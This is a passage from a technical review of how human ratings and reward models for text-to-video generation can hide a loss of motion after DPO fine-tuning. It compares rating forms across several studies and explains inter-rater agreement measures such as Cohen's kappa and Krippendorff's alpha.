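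*SafeSora* (2024) reverses the order. Its raters first compare two videos on instruction following, correctness, informativeness and aesthetics. They then choose the more helpful video, deciding for themselves which of the four matters most. Motion falls, unexpectedly, under informativeness. In a worked example with two people running across a bridge, the analysis covers deformed legs under correctness, and running movements and fluttering hair under informativeness. A rater who follows this scheme has at least thought about movement before giving an overall answer.

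Making motion an explicit criterion raises another difficulty, because more motion isn't always better. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) deals with this by asking AI judges whether the motion is appropriate for a static or dynamic scene. With that wording, judges would penalise a motionless dancer but not a still landscape.

These studies used different clips, generators and judges, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wording. Wu and colleagues' instructions probably explain part of the bias in their data, because they left out the one quality that the still clips lacked. The instructions are unlikely to explain all of it, because raters in the separate data that Xu and colleagues collected also gave clips almost no credit for the amount of motion. Both results would occur without any rater disliking movement if raters gave motion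 little weight and the generators' moving clips had more flaws.

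## Which rating would register the loss?

A single overall vote can hide lost motion. Separate ratings can reveal it only if one of them measures how much the clip moves. Ratings for motion smoothness, temporal consistency, visual quality and text alignment can all improve while a dancer slows to a stop.

Something close to this happened when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their generator with ordinary DPO. These are automatic scores on MotionBench:

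| Score | Base model | After ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Motion smoothness (VBench) | 93.56 | 97.43 |
| Temporal consistency (VisionReward) | 0.154 | 0.239 |
| Visual quality (VisionReward) | 0.112 | 0.172 |
| Text alignment (VisionReward) | 0.261 | 0.355 |
| Dynamic degree (VBench) | 83.69 | 72.55 |

Without the dynamic degree score, a developer would see four improvements and no decline. People rating the same four qualities could plausibly reach the same result, because a slower clip has fewer jerks and gives a limb less chance to change shape. The rise in text alignment is more surprising, since every MotionBench prompt describes a dynamic human action. VisionReward's alignment questions are about the prompt as a whole, so better-looking people and settings may have outweighed the weaker movement.

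### How published forms define motion

*Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between updating a reward model and updating the generator. The first version of the reward model was trained on ratings from ten annotators, who marked clips as good, normal or bad on three axes. Smoothness, the motion axis, means that movements are "smooth, coherent, and logically consistent", obey physical laws and have no abrupt transitions. Faithfulness means that people and objects look real, without severed limbs or deformed features. Semantic consistency means that the clip matches the prompt, and its definition mentions subject, number, colour, scene and style, but not actions.

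A rating of good means the annotator sees no flaws. A motionless skateboarder with normal limbs has no visible flaw in smoothness or faithfulness. The smoothness definition also mentions how people should behave in the given context, so a strict annotator could object that someone halfway down a ramp ought to be moving. But none of the three definitions includes the amount of motion.

Even so, the generator gained motion over three rounds of training. CogVideoX-2B's dynamic degree rose from 59.86 to 69.46, and its smoothness rose slightly. Using a form that can't record a loss of motion therefore doesn't necessarily cause one. Yang and colleagues also monitored VBench scores during training and discarded reward-model updates that made them worse. Since VBench includes dynamic degree, that check may have protected motion even though the form omitted it.

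*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced VideoReward, a reward model that scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. The annotators' guidelines list six considerations for motion quality: stability between frames, physical plausibility, movement that is harmonious and not stiff, clean edges on moving things, motion that is easy to identify, and "dynamic degree".

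The guidelines describe dynamic degree as clear movement that avoids still scenes, so the amount of motion counts only as a minimum. Once a scene isn't still, the guidelines give no reason to prefer the clip that moves more. The reward model's instructions set a similar minimum, with a low motion score for any video that "is largely static or has little movement".

Wu and colleagues declined to evaluate their generators with VideoReward because it has only this one motion score, and they wanted to measure the smoothness and the strength of motion separately. Like an overall preference, a single motion score can improve even when the amount of motion falls. Suppose a rater scores each of the six considerations out of 10 and averages them. The base model's clip gets 5, 4, 6, 5 and 6 on the first five and 8 on the amount of motion, for an average of 5.7. The fine-tuned clip gets 8, 7, 7, 7 and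 8, but only 5 on the amount of motion, for an average of 7.0. The motion quality score rises by 1.3 points even though the amount of motion falls by 3.

VideoReward penalizes a complete freeze more reliably than VisionReward does. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame for the full length. VideoReward scored the frozen copy above the original in only 18% to 20% of cases, depending on which frame they repeated. VisionReward did so in 68% to 71%.

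Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to VisionReward's learned weights, since VideoReward takes a plain average of its scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because a plain average of three scores unaffected by stillness wouldn't penalise a frozen copy either. VideoReward's rule about static videos probably explains much of the difference. The test covers only frozen copies, so VideoReward might still not penalise a dance that has merely slowed down.

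VisionReward has much better questions about the amount of motion, even though they account for less than 3% of its total weight. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate the object's motion on a five-step scale from static to highly dynamic, and the camera's motion on another. The model's yes/no questions about the amount of motion come from these two scales. Smoothness, physical laws and whether an object keeps its shape all have their own questions. A clip in which the camera circles a motionless skateboarder therefore gets a low rating for object motion and a high one for camera motion. VBench and VideoScore also rate the amount of motion separately from their other axes, but they don't distinguish object motion from camera motion.

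The amount of motion may also be easier to judge than the other qualities. Xu and colleagues tested five AI models on 1,308 questions about stability, amount of motion, physics and shape preservation, and all five were most accurate on the amount of motion. VisionReward answered 75% of the questions about amount of motion correctly, compared with 65% to 72% for the other three qualities. People may find different questions difficult than the models do.

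### Three clips on three forms

The table compares the forms using three hypothetical clips for the prompt "A skateboarder performs jumps". In the first, the skateboarder is frozen at the top of a ramp. In the second, she rolls down and makes a low, clean jump. In the third, she jumps high and spins, but one leg bends the wrong way. Nobody has rated these clips, so the entries show only what the wording of each form suggests.

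| Form | Frozen | Low, clean jump | High jump, deformed leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dual-IPO*: smoothness, faithfulness, semantic consistency | Good on smoothness and faithfulness; good or normal on consistency | Good on all three | Good or normal on smoothness; bad on faithfulness; good on consistency |
| VideoReward: visual quality, motion quality, text alignment | High visual quality; low motion quality; low alignment | High on all three | Low visual quality; middling motion quality; high alignment |
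| VisionReward: motion amount, shape, alignment and others | Object static; shape maintained; some requirements met | Object dynamic; shape maintained; all requirements met | Object highly dynamic; shape flawed; all requirements met |

Suppose the base model produces the high jump and the fine-tuned model produces the low one. On the *Dual-IPO* form, the faithfulness rating improves and no rating gets worse. On VideoReward's form, visual quality improves, and motion quality probably does too. Only VisionReward's form records both the reduced motion and the better-shaped leg.

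If the fine-tuned model produces the frozen clip instead, VideoReward's form should also show the loss, in lower scores for motion quality and text alignment. But a low motion score could mean that the skateboarder hardly moves or that she moves badly, so the developer would have to watch the clips to tell which. A deformed leg can also lower two of the high jump's scores, because VideoReward's instructions list abnormal bodies under visual quality and missing body parts under motion quality.

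The frozen clip and the low jump could get identical ratings on the *Dual-IPO* form. Its pairwise version might separate them, because it asks annotators which clip has "more natural and continuous motion". An annotator could reasonably choose the jump because the frozen clip has no motion. But another could decide that neither clip looks unnatural and call the pair a tie, which the rules allow when the annotator can't distinguish the two.

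### How much motion does the prompt call for?

A text alignment rating can catch a missing action, since a skateboarder who never leaves the ground hasn't performed any jumps. It is much less likely to catch a weaker action, because a low jump is still a jump. VideoReward's instructions say that motion should match the prompt in "type, scale, and direction", but that only helps if the prompt specifies a scale. One of the example prompts Wu and colleagues used to select their training data, "A figure skater executes a powerful leap", gives a rater some reason to object to a small hop.

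Even a missing action can have little effect on a rating that also covers everything else in the prompt. Another of their examples has two hip-hop dancers locking and popping in unison on a rooftop in the rain. A still clip could get the rain, the rooftop and both dancers right. Annotators using VisionReward's form judge what share of the prompt's requirements the clip meets, so losing the whole dance might lower the rating by only a step or two. VideoReward's alignment score likewise combines motion with subject, environment, style and camera movement.

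Rating the amount of motion without regard to the prompt causes the opposite problem. More motion is wrong for a prompt like "a bowl of fruit on a table", but VideoReward's motion score can't reflect this, because Liu and colleagues designed the model to compute its visual and motion scores from the video alone, before it processes the prompt. They found that otherwise the same video could get a different visual-quality score with a different prompt.

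Giving each axis its own position in the input raised VideoReward's agreement with people from 72.4% to 74.7% on its own benchmark, in pairs where people had a clear preference on motion quality. But a model that hasn't processed the prompt can't distinguish a still life that is correctly motionless from a motionless skateboarder who should be moving, and its instructions give both a low motion score. A generator trained to raise that score could learn to add motion to objects that should stay still.

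One solution is to ask raters whether a clip has as much motion as the prompt calls for. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* uses a similar question with AI judges. Here is how the answers might compare with those to a plain question about amount, again by reasoning and not from any ratings:

| Prompt and clips | Which clip moves more? | Does the clip have as much motion as the prompt calls for? |
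|---|---|---|
| Skateboarder: the base clip has a high jump, the fine-tuned clip is frozen | Base | Base yes, fine-tuned no |
| Skateboarder: the base clip has a high jump, the fine-tuned clip a low one | Base | Yes for both |
| Bowl of fruit: the fruit wobbles in the base clip and is still in the fine-tuned clip | Base | Yes for both, though the base clip has too much |

The plain question detects both losses on the skateboarding prompt, but it would also count the repaired fruit bowl as a loss. The prompt-relative question avoids that mistake but misses the weaker jump. That miss matters if the developer wants to know whether the generator has lost motion, but not if they only want to know whether someone who asks for a jump gets one.

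The prompt-relative question is also poorly worded, because "as much motion as the prompt calls for" literally sets only a minimum, so the wobbling fruit passes. If raters were asked whether the amount of motion was right, a "no" could mean too little or too much. A scale from "far too little" through "about right" to "far too much" would show which, and some raters might put the low jump at "slightly too little". But they would still have to imagine how high the skateboarder should jump, since the prompt doesn't specify a height.

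Wu and colleagues kept the plain question and controlled the prompts instead. For MotionBench, they told GPT-4o to select prompts that describe complex, coordinated movement, to ignore any camera motion, and to reject a prompt when in doubt. Few clips in such a set should be still, so a rater who chooses the clip with more motion will rarely penalise one for being correctly still. But the rater could make the wrong choice on the popping prompt, where a dancer who flails both arms would beat one who correctly isolates a shoulder.

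## Do separate ratings reveal what the overall preference hides?

Wu and colleagues measured the amount of motion automatically and also asked people about it. In their user study, which covers all 128 prompts in VideoJAM-bench, participants compared clips from two versions of the generator and gave a preference on each of four axes. The versions include StructuralDPO, trained with DPO on the matched pairs made from real footage, and DenseDPO, trained with DPO on matched pairs that people labelled second by second.

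| Comparison | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Motion amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseDPO against ordinary DPO | About level | About level | About level | DenseDPO clearly ahead |
| StructuralDPO against ordinary DPO | Ordinary DPO ahead | Ordinary DPO ahead | Ordinary DPO ahead | StructuralDPO ahead |
| DenseDPO against StructuralDPO | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead |
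| DenseDPO against the base model | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead |

Without the motion rating, DenseDPO and ordinary DPO would look about equally good, and StructuralDPO would look like a step backwards.

The comparison between DenseDPO and ordinary DPO is the most convincing of the four because the two were level on visual quality. Raters may score clean clips too highly on other axes, but that can't easily explain the gap in motion here.

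Participants may have given DenseDPO's cleaner clips credit for motion that wasn't there, which could explain part of its win over the base model. The two models' automatic motion scores are nearly the same. But participants may instead have seen movement that the scores missed.

The study doesn't compare ordinary DPO with the base model, so it can't show whether people notice the loss of motion. DenseDPO beat both on motion, but that doesn't show which of the two produced more of it. The evidence that ordinary DPO removed motion from this generator therefore still comes from automatic scores.

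Wu and colleagues also don't report how many people took part, how often they agreed, or whether they were asked which clip was better overall. Comparing StructuralDPO with ordinary DPO would have been ideal for that last question, because StructuralDPO was ahead on motion and ordinary DPO was ahead on everything else. If raters care as little about motion as VisionReward's fitted weights suggest, ordinary DPO would have won the overall vote, but nobody has reported testing this prediction on these clips.

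### An overall vote beside an automatic motion score

Xu and colleagues asked people for an overall choice but didn't ask separately about motion. They generated four clips for each of roughly 22,000 prompts with CogVideoX-2B, used VisionReward to select about 9,400 pairs, and fine-tuned the generator on them. They also fine-tuned a version with VideoScore as the reward model. Five annotators then compared clips and picked the better one overall.

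The VisionReward version had a win rate 31.6% higher than the VideoScore version's. Without ties, that would be about 57 wins in 100 if the figure is a relative difference, or about 66 if it is in percentage points. Either way, the annotators favoured the VisionReward version. VisionReward's own scores for the generators show what else differed:

| VisionReward score on MonetBench | Base model | Tuned with VideoScore | Tuned with VisionReward |
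|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.272 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| Physics | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| Preservation | 0.584 | 0.557 | 0.661 |
| Dynamic | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.036 |

So the annotators favoured the version with the lowest dynamic score. This is what we would expect if an overall preference hid a loss of motion, but the 0.036 comes from the same model that chose the training pairs, not from human ratings. The annotators were not asked which clip moved more, and they might have disagreed with the model.

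The dynamic score also leaves out object motion, because all four of VisionReward's questions about it have a weight of zero. A skateboarder could stop moving without changing the score. The fall in the score would then reflect only a loss of camera movement, and the annotators may have preferred a steadier camera.

The same problem weakens the rule that a winner must score at least as high as the loser on every dimension, because a pair could satisfy that rule even if the winner's subject moved much less. Wu and colleagues must have calculated their VisionReward motion scores in some other way, because those scores reach 0.858 and the published weights allow at most about 0.16. Their scores may also ignore object motion, but VBench's dynamic degree, which does count it, also fell under ordinary DPO.

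Xu and colleagues saved a copy of the generator every 40 training steps and kept the one with the highest total reward as the final model. The amount of motion makes up less than 3% of VisionReward's total weight, so a copy that had lost motion could easily have the highest reward.

### What the frozen copies show

Wu and colleagues' test with 10,000 frozen clips is about reward models, but they draw a conclusion from it about how to question people. The results were much the same for each of the four frames they tried repeating:

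| Repeated frame | VisionReward prefers the frozen copy | VideoReward prefers the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.63% | 20.33% |
| 24 | 68.28% | 17.76% |
| 48 | 69.84% | 17.72% |
| 96 | 69.06% | 17.91% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the result to VisionReward's weights, which Xu and colleagues fitted to people's overall choices. Wu and colleagues take the result as a reason to collect separate ratings instead, though they call their analysis preliminary.

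The contrast between the two models is less direct than it sounds, because VisionReward also learned from separate judgements. Its annotators answered questions about each quality of a clip, and Xu and colleagues used overall preferences only at the end, to decide how much each answer should count. The test is therefore evidence more about how to combine ratings than about which ratings to collect.

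It is also hard to attribute this to the weights alone, because besides VideoReward's rule about static videos, the two models had different training data and annotations, different starting vision-language models, and different training procedures.

A cleaner test would keep VisionReward's answers to its 64 questions but weight them equally. If the frozen copies then lost, the fitted weights would be the likely reason they win now. But they might still win, because only eight of the questions are about the amount of motion, while 23 are about stability, physics and preservation, and a frozen copy should do well on many of those.

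No person judged the frozen copies, so there is no human figure to compare with the 70%. On the matched pairs that Wu and colleagues' labellers did judge, leaving out ties, VisionReward, which prefers frozen copies, picked the human favourite 62.11% of the time, compared with 59.65% for VideoReward. But the two clips in a matched pair move in much the same way, so this check couldn't have exposed a preference for stillness.

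Wu and colleagues also used VisionReward to label matched pairs for training. The resulting generator had a motion score of 0.622 on VideoJAM-bench, compared with 0.652 after training on human labels and 0.680 for the base model. The extra loss of motion doesn't clearly support their argument, because it may not come from weights fitted to overall preferences. Labels from GPT o3, which they had asked only about artefacts, led to almost the same score, 0.621. The AI labels also covered pairs from all 55,000 training clips, while the human labels covered 30,000 pairs.

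### Raters who answered both questions

The most direct test would ask the same people about the same clips twice, once about motion and once overall. Two groups have run studies of this kind. Yang and colleagues, who developed the motion-weighted training method McSc, had people compare 100 groups of clips on instruction following, motion, visual quality and overall performance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Generative Details*, had 20 people compare clips for 50 VBench prompts on visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall quality. (This is a different group from the VBench developers.)

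Huang and Zhang's method, LocalDPO, needs no human preferences for training. It uses a real clip as the winner of each pair. To make the loser, it has the generator redraw a few irregular patches of the same clip, which usually introduces distortions or blur. The user study compares LocalDPO with the base model, supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO, and allows ties.

These are the main comparisons, with automatic motion scores on VBench prompts. The McSc scores are dynamic degree on VideoCrafter2, and the LocalDPO scores are VideoReward's motion quality, which combines smoothness, realism and a minimum amount of motion.

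| Comparison | Raters' choice on motion | Raters' overall choice | Automatic motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| McSc against VideoDPO | McSc | McSc | 43.26 against 32.64 |
| McSc against supervised fine-tuning | McSc | McSc | 43.26 against 40.06 |
| LocalDPO against base, CogVideoX-2B | LocalDPO | LocalDPO | 0.717 against 0.774 |
| LocalDPO against ordinary DPO, CogVideoX-2B | LocalDPO | LocalDPO | 0.717 against 0.807 |
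| LocalDPO against base, CogVideoX-5B | LocalDPO | LocalDPO | 1.668 against 1.601 |
| LocalDPO against base, Wan2.1-1.3B | LocalDPO | LocalDPO | 0.547 against 0.547 |

The raters' choice on motion and their overall choice never disagree. But these comparisons are poorly suited to finding a disagreement, so this is only weak evidence that overall preferences hide little.

McSc did better than VideoDPO on every automatic score that Yang and colleagues report for the two, including motion smoothness and subject consistency, so an overall preference for McSc would not hide a loss on any of them. Comparing VideoDPO with the base model would have been far more informative, because VideoDPO lowered dynamic degree by about 10 points but raised VBench's total score from 80.44 to 81.93. Yang and colleagues' human evaluation didn't include that pair.

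In the LocalDPO study, fine-tuning CogVideoX-2B raised VideoReward's scores for visual quality by 0.093 and text alignment by 0.033, but lowered its score for motion quality by 0.057. The overall score is the sum of the three, so it rose by 0.070 and hid the drop in motion quality. On the VideoJAM prompts, motion quality fell by 0.072 while the overall score again rose by 0.070. These changes are small and come without margins of error, and motion quality didn't noticeably fall on the other two generators.

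Raters nevertheless preferred LocalDPO's motion to the base model's on CogVideoX-2B. A person who sees fewer warped hands could reasonably call the motion better even if there is less of it. VideoReward could also be wrong about such a small difference. Huang and colleagues don't report a human rating or an automatic score for the amount of motion alone, so their results can't show whether the clips lost motion.

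Comparing win rates can also miss pairs where raters preferred one clip overall but the other for its motion. Suppose raters prefer a fine-tuned model on motion in 60 of 100 pairs and overall in 60. Those could be the same 60 pairs, or the two sets could share as few as 20. If they share only 20, raters chose the fine-tuned clip overall in 40 pairs where they thought the other clip had better motion, yet the published win rates would be identical. To find these hidden losses, a study has to report how often the same rater answered the two questions differently for the same pair.

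All of these comparisons also test a new method against its rivals, and the people who run them want the new method to win on every rating. A fine-tuned model that won overall but lost on motion would be the most useful case for this question, but that result would do little to promote a new method.

### A motion rating that went up

Separate ratings can also fail to show a loss. In *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) had 30 people score clips from 1 to 5 on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The clips came from CogVideoX-2B before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after the paper's own form of DPO, which uses real clips as winners and reversed, shuffled or blurred copies of them as losers.

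Cheng and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning reduced image problems but left the clips with a limited range of motion, and that their two examples tend towards static frames. But the raters' motion score rose from 2.32 to 2.92.

The question probably contributed to this result. Raters gave a single motion score after considering whether the video was almost static, whether its dynamics made sense, and whether the movement was continuous and smooth. A clip with less motion could lose a point for being almost static but gain more for sensible dynamics and smooth movement. The question could also easily confuse someone filling in dozens of scores, because "yes" is a bad answer to "Is the video almost static?" but a good answer to the other two parts.

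Another possibility is that the clips didn't become stiller on average. The raters' visual quality score fell from 3.12 to 2.98, which doesn't fit the description of cleaner images either, so the two examples may be unrepresentative. Cheng and colleagues publish no measurement of the amount of motion that could decide between these explanations. They also didn't ask raters for an overall preference, and the overall figure in their results is the average of the three ratings.

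None of these studies isolates the effect of asking about motion separately. Wu and colleagues asked people about motion amount but report no overall choice, and Xu and colleagues did the reverse. The groups that asked both questions compared models for which the two answers were likely to agree.

### Does the loss matter if viewers don't mind?

Calling a preference for still clips a "bias" implies that raters are making a mistake, but they may not be. People judge a clip as a whole, and if a clean static clip looks more realistic to them, as Wu and colleagues argue, they have a good reason to choose it. Some of the base model's movement was also flicker and bending limbs, which nobody wants back. On this view, the overall preference was correct, and a motion rating would only record a change that viewers were happy to accept.

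This argument works well for prompts that need little movement. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is a man and a woman chatting on a beach volleyball court, and Yang and colleagues show a campfire at night. A viewer loses little if the people gesture less or the flames flicker more gently. Another of Yang and colleagues' prompts is for coffee beans falling into a bowl in slow motion, where faster movement would be wrong. Xu and colleagues drew their prompts from a collection written by real users. If most of those users wanted scenes like these, the annotators may have had good reason to ignore a lower dynamic score.

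It works much less well for prompts that ask for an action. Huang and colleagues also have a prompt about a woman spinning a basketball on her finger. If the ball doesn't spin, the clip doesn't show what the user asked for, however good her hands look. Raters may be more forgiving about this than the person who wrote the prompt, because they only choose between two clips and don't need to use either.

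Even on an action prompt, a rater can sensibly choose the still clip. If one skateboarder never jumps and the other jumps with a leg bent backwards, both clips are failures, and the still one may be less unpleasant to watch. Choosing it doesn't mean the rater is content without the jump, because neither clip showed a clean one. DPO can't make this distinction because it uses only which clip won, so training may reduce movement even on prompts where the generator could have produced a clean jump.

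For some uses, the average viewer's preference is the wrong standard. Yang and colleagues mention robotic simulation as an application of video generators. A beautiful clip of a robot arm that never moves is useless to someone who wants to know what happens when the arm picks up a cup. Someone who makes dance tutorials has much the same problem.

The DenseDPO user study weakens the argument further because it suggests that, whatever viewers thought of the trade, this generator could have gained the other improvements without losing that motion.

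Comparing DenseDPO with ordinary DPO could also show whether viewers mind the lost motion. Since the two are about level on the other three axes, an overall vote between them would mostly measure how much people care about the difference in motion. An even split would be good evidence that they don't care, particularly on VideoJAM-bench, where the prompts call for difficult movement. A clear win for DenseDPO would mean that they do, and that training ordinary DPO on overall preferences had reduced motion that viewers wanted.

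## Do raters agree less when they judge each quality separately?

A separate motion rating is of little use if raters disagree about it. One direct comparison suggests that trained raters can be about as consistent on separate questions as on an overall preference. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, had people answer both kinds of question about the same pairs of clips. Trained laboratory raters agreed slightly more on motion quality than on which clip they preferred, while the opposite was true of paid crowd workers.

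Agreement figures are easy to misread, because papers calculate them in different ways and some of the methods give credit for luck.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of clips on which two raters give the same answer. It doesn't correct for chance, so two raters who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree on about half the clips.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the matches that two raters would reach by chance:

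κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the percentage agreement, written as a fraction. Pₑ is the agreement to expect if both raters kept their usual mix of answers but handed them out at random. For a yes/no question, with raters A and B,

Pₑ = (A's share of yes × B's share of yes) + (A's share of no × B's share of no)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 clips and each says yes half the time, the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6.

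Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works from disagreements:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two judgements of the same clip, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two judgements drawn at random from the whole pool. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. On a five-point scale, for example, researchers often square the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

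### What does 89% agreement mean?

Xu and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on 89.33% of the yes/no answers about videos. That sounds excellent, but kappa depends heavily on how often the annotators said yes. The shares in this table are assumptions, since Xu and colleagues' figure doesn't come with them:

| Assumed share of yes answers | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 89.33% agreement |
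|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.41 |
| 94% | 89% | 0.05 |

If both annotators say yes to 90% of clips, their answers can match most of the time even if they disagree about which clips deserve a no. In the 90% row, when one annotator says no, the other says no less than half the time. For a question like "Does the dancer move?", the rare no would reveal the lost motion. Xu and colleagues found that yes and no answers were unbalanced and evened them out before training VisionReward, so the 50% row probably overstates how well annotators agree on at least some of the questions.

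Kappa can be low even when raters make few mistakes. If nearly every clip in a set moves well, there are few still clips to identify, and a handful of mistakes can lower kappa a lot.

The yes/no format also raises the agreement percentage by itself. For example, VisionReward turns its five-step scale for object motion into four yes/no questions. Two annotators who always choose neighbouring steps never give the same rating, yet their answers match on three of the four questions, or 75%. Annotators could reach 89% agreement on such a scale by choosing the same step for only 57% of clips and neighbouring steps for the rest.

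### The same raters on the same clips

Zhang and colleagues made clips with five generators, including Gen-2 and Pika, and had raters compare them in pairs. Each pair got six questions. Four were about video quality, temporal quality, motion quality and text alignment, one was about ethics, and one asked which video the rater preferred. Five people from each group judged each pair. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

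| Question | Laboratory raters without training | Laboratory raters with training | Crowd workers with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.451 |
| Temporal quality | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.369 |
| Motion quality | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.249 |
| Text alignment | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.366 |
| Ethical robustness | 0.055 | 0.107 | 0.177 |
| Overall preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.297 |

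Without training, raters agreed less on motion quality, temporal quality and text alignment than on their overall preference. With training, most of this gap disappeared. Agreement was then lower than for overall preference only on text alignment and ethics among laboratory raters, and only on motion and ethics among crowd workers.

All of these figures are low by Krippendorff's standard. If raters had only two options and used them equally often, an alpha of 0.321 would mean that two raters agreed on about 66% of pairs, and an alpha of 0.284 about 64%. So the advantage for motion among the trained laboratory raters is about two pairs in a hundred.

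Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement between the two trained groups, which was 0.338 for motion quality, higher than within either group. On average, raters shouldn't agree more across groups than they do within both groups. Either the figures come from different sets of pairs or differences of a few hundredths don't mean much.

Although agreement on single pairs was low, the crowd workers and the trained laboratory raters ranked the five generators in the same order when their ratings were averaged over all 2,000 pairs. Individual errors partly cancel out over that many comparisons, so motion ratings that are unreliable for one pair of dancers may still show, on average, which of two generators produces better motion.

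This isn't a clean test of separate ratings against an overall preference. Raters were told to base their preference on their five earlier answers as well as their own taste, so answering those questions first may have made their preferences more consistent. The motion question also combined several qualities, including naturalness, smoothness, physical laws and whether there was enough suitable movement. Raters might agree more if asked only which clip moves more, because they wouldn't have to weigh smoothness against the amount of movement, but this study can't confirm that.

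The clips also differ from those in a fine-tuning study. Gen-2 was clearly ahead of the other four generators and appears in four of the ten possible pairings, which probably made many choices easy. A base model and its fine-tuned version may be much harder to tell apart. Agreement can be low when clips hardly differ on an axis. The ethics question had the lowest agreement in every group, plausibly because most of the clips raised no ethical issue.

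### Overall choices can disagree for a different reason

Two people can see the same things in a pair of clips and still prefer different ones if they give motion different weights. In the earlier invented example, a rater who gave motion a weight of 0.3 chose the fine-tuned clip 69% of the time, and one who gave it a weight of 1.5 chose that clip 40% of the time. Two such raters would make the same overall choice in 46% of cases. If both are asked which clip moves more, each picks the base clip 73% of the time, and they agree in 61% of cases.

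In this example, the two raters agree more on separate questions because they no longer have to decide which quality matters most. Real raters may weigh the qualities more similarly than these two do, which would make the benefit smaller. Separate questions also create a new source of disagreement if raters understand "motion quality" differently.

Raters can also disagree because the better clip can change from one second to the next. In more than 60% of the matched pairs that Wu and colleagues had labelled, each clip was preferred for at least one second, though the figure may be different for ordinary pairs. One rater might remember the clean opening of a dance and another the twisted arm at the end, so they could agree about every second and still disagree about the whole clip.

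### Why a tie isn't a disagreement

About two thirds of Wu and colleagues' 30,000 ordinary pairs ended as ties. A tie is a judgement that two clips are about equally good, so the high tie rate doesn't show that raters disagreed severely. Raters who all called every pair a tie would agree completely, while two raters who always picked opposite winners would disagree on every pair without producing any ties.

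Wu and colleagues assigned two labellers to each pair and had a reviewer correct errors. The number of ties after this review doesn't measure how often the two labellers initially disagreed.

The ties show that labellers often find it hard to make an overall choice. Wu and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the several qualities that affect a preference, some of which conflict. The conflict between motion and cleanness can't be the only one, because the matched pairs, which have the same movement, produced about as many ties. But matched clips are also more alike in general, which gives labellers another reason to call a tie.

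Agreement can be high even when raters call many ties, as the human study in *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) shows. The paper introduces a method for fine-tuning a video generator with feedback from an AI model that can interpret video. Sixteen annotators compared the fine-tuned generator with its base model on 600 pairs of videos, three for each of 200 prompts. They judged only prompt fidelity, meaning whether the things, actions and relations in the prompt appear in the video, and could call a tie if neither video was clearly better.

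Annotators chose a tie in 54% of the 9,600 judgements, the fine-tuned generator in 29% and the base model in 17%. According to the paper, the ties occurred because the base model already handled many of the prompts well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72. Given how often each answer was chosen, two annotators would match by chance about 40% of the time. If the calculation treated all mismatches as equally serious, an alpha of 0.72 means that they matched about 83% of the time.

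The gap between 0.72 and the 0.236 to 0.366 that Zhang and colleagues' trained groups reached on text alignment doesn't show that asking one question at a time works better. The studies used different generators, prompts and raters, and Zhang and colleagues' text alignment question concentrated on objects and style. The similarity between a base model and its fine-tuned version may also have raised agreement, because annotators who can't see a difference will agree if they can all call a tie, but would have to guess if forced to choose.

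The *Diffusion-DRF* study shows that people can agree well on a single quality under favourable conditions. It had no question about motion or overall preference, so it can't show whether raters would have agreed less on either.

### What makes raters agree more?

Training made raters agree much more in Zhang and colleagues' study, especially about motion. Untrained raters saw only a one-line question for each quality. Trained raters also got guidance, with two or three things to consider for most questions and a worked example for each. Alpha for motion quality nearly doubled, from 0.164 to 0.321, while alpha for overall preference rose by a little under half.

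That pattern makes sense if people already know which clip they prefer but need help understanding what "motion quality" covers. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the untrained raters' poor results mainly to different interpretations of the definitions. But they list the trained and untrained raters as separate groups of only five people each, so some of the improvement may come from who was in each group.

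Agreement on motion between the untrained laboratory raters and the crowd workers was only 0.088. With training, it rose to the 0.338 mentioned above. Yet training is rare in published user studies. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on video generation, 45 of which included a human evaluation. Only eight trained the raters they had recruited themselves, and only two used inter-rater agreement to check rating quality.

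Xu and colleagues gave their annotators more than ten examples for each judgement, along with training and inspections. They credit these efforts for the 89.33% but don't compare it with a figure from annotators who had fewer examples. Neither study separates the effect of the examples from the rest of the training.

Researchers disagree about whether to show raters one clip or two. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs because, based on earlier work, they consider scores for single clips more complicated and noisier. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, argues that both pairwise choices and scores for single clips are too ambiguous. Its annotators saw one video at a time and marked it pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformity of the subject and match with the prompt. The paper reports that this reduced noise in the labels and improved agreement.

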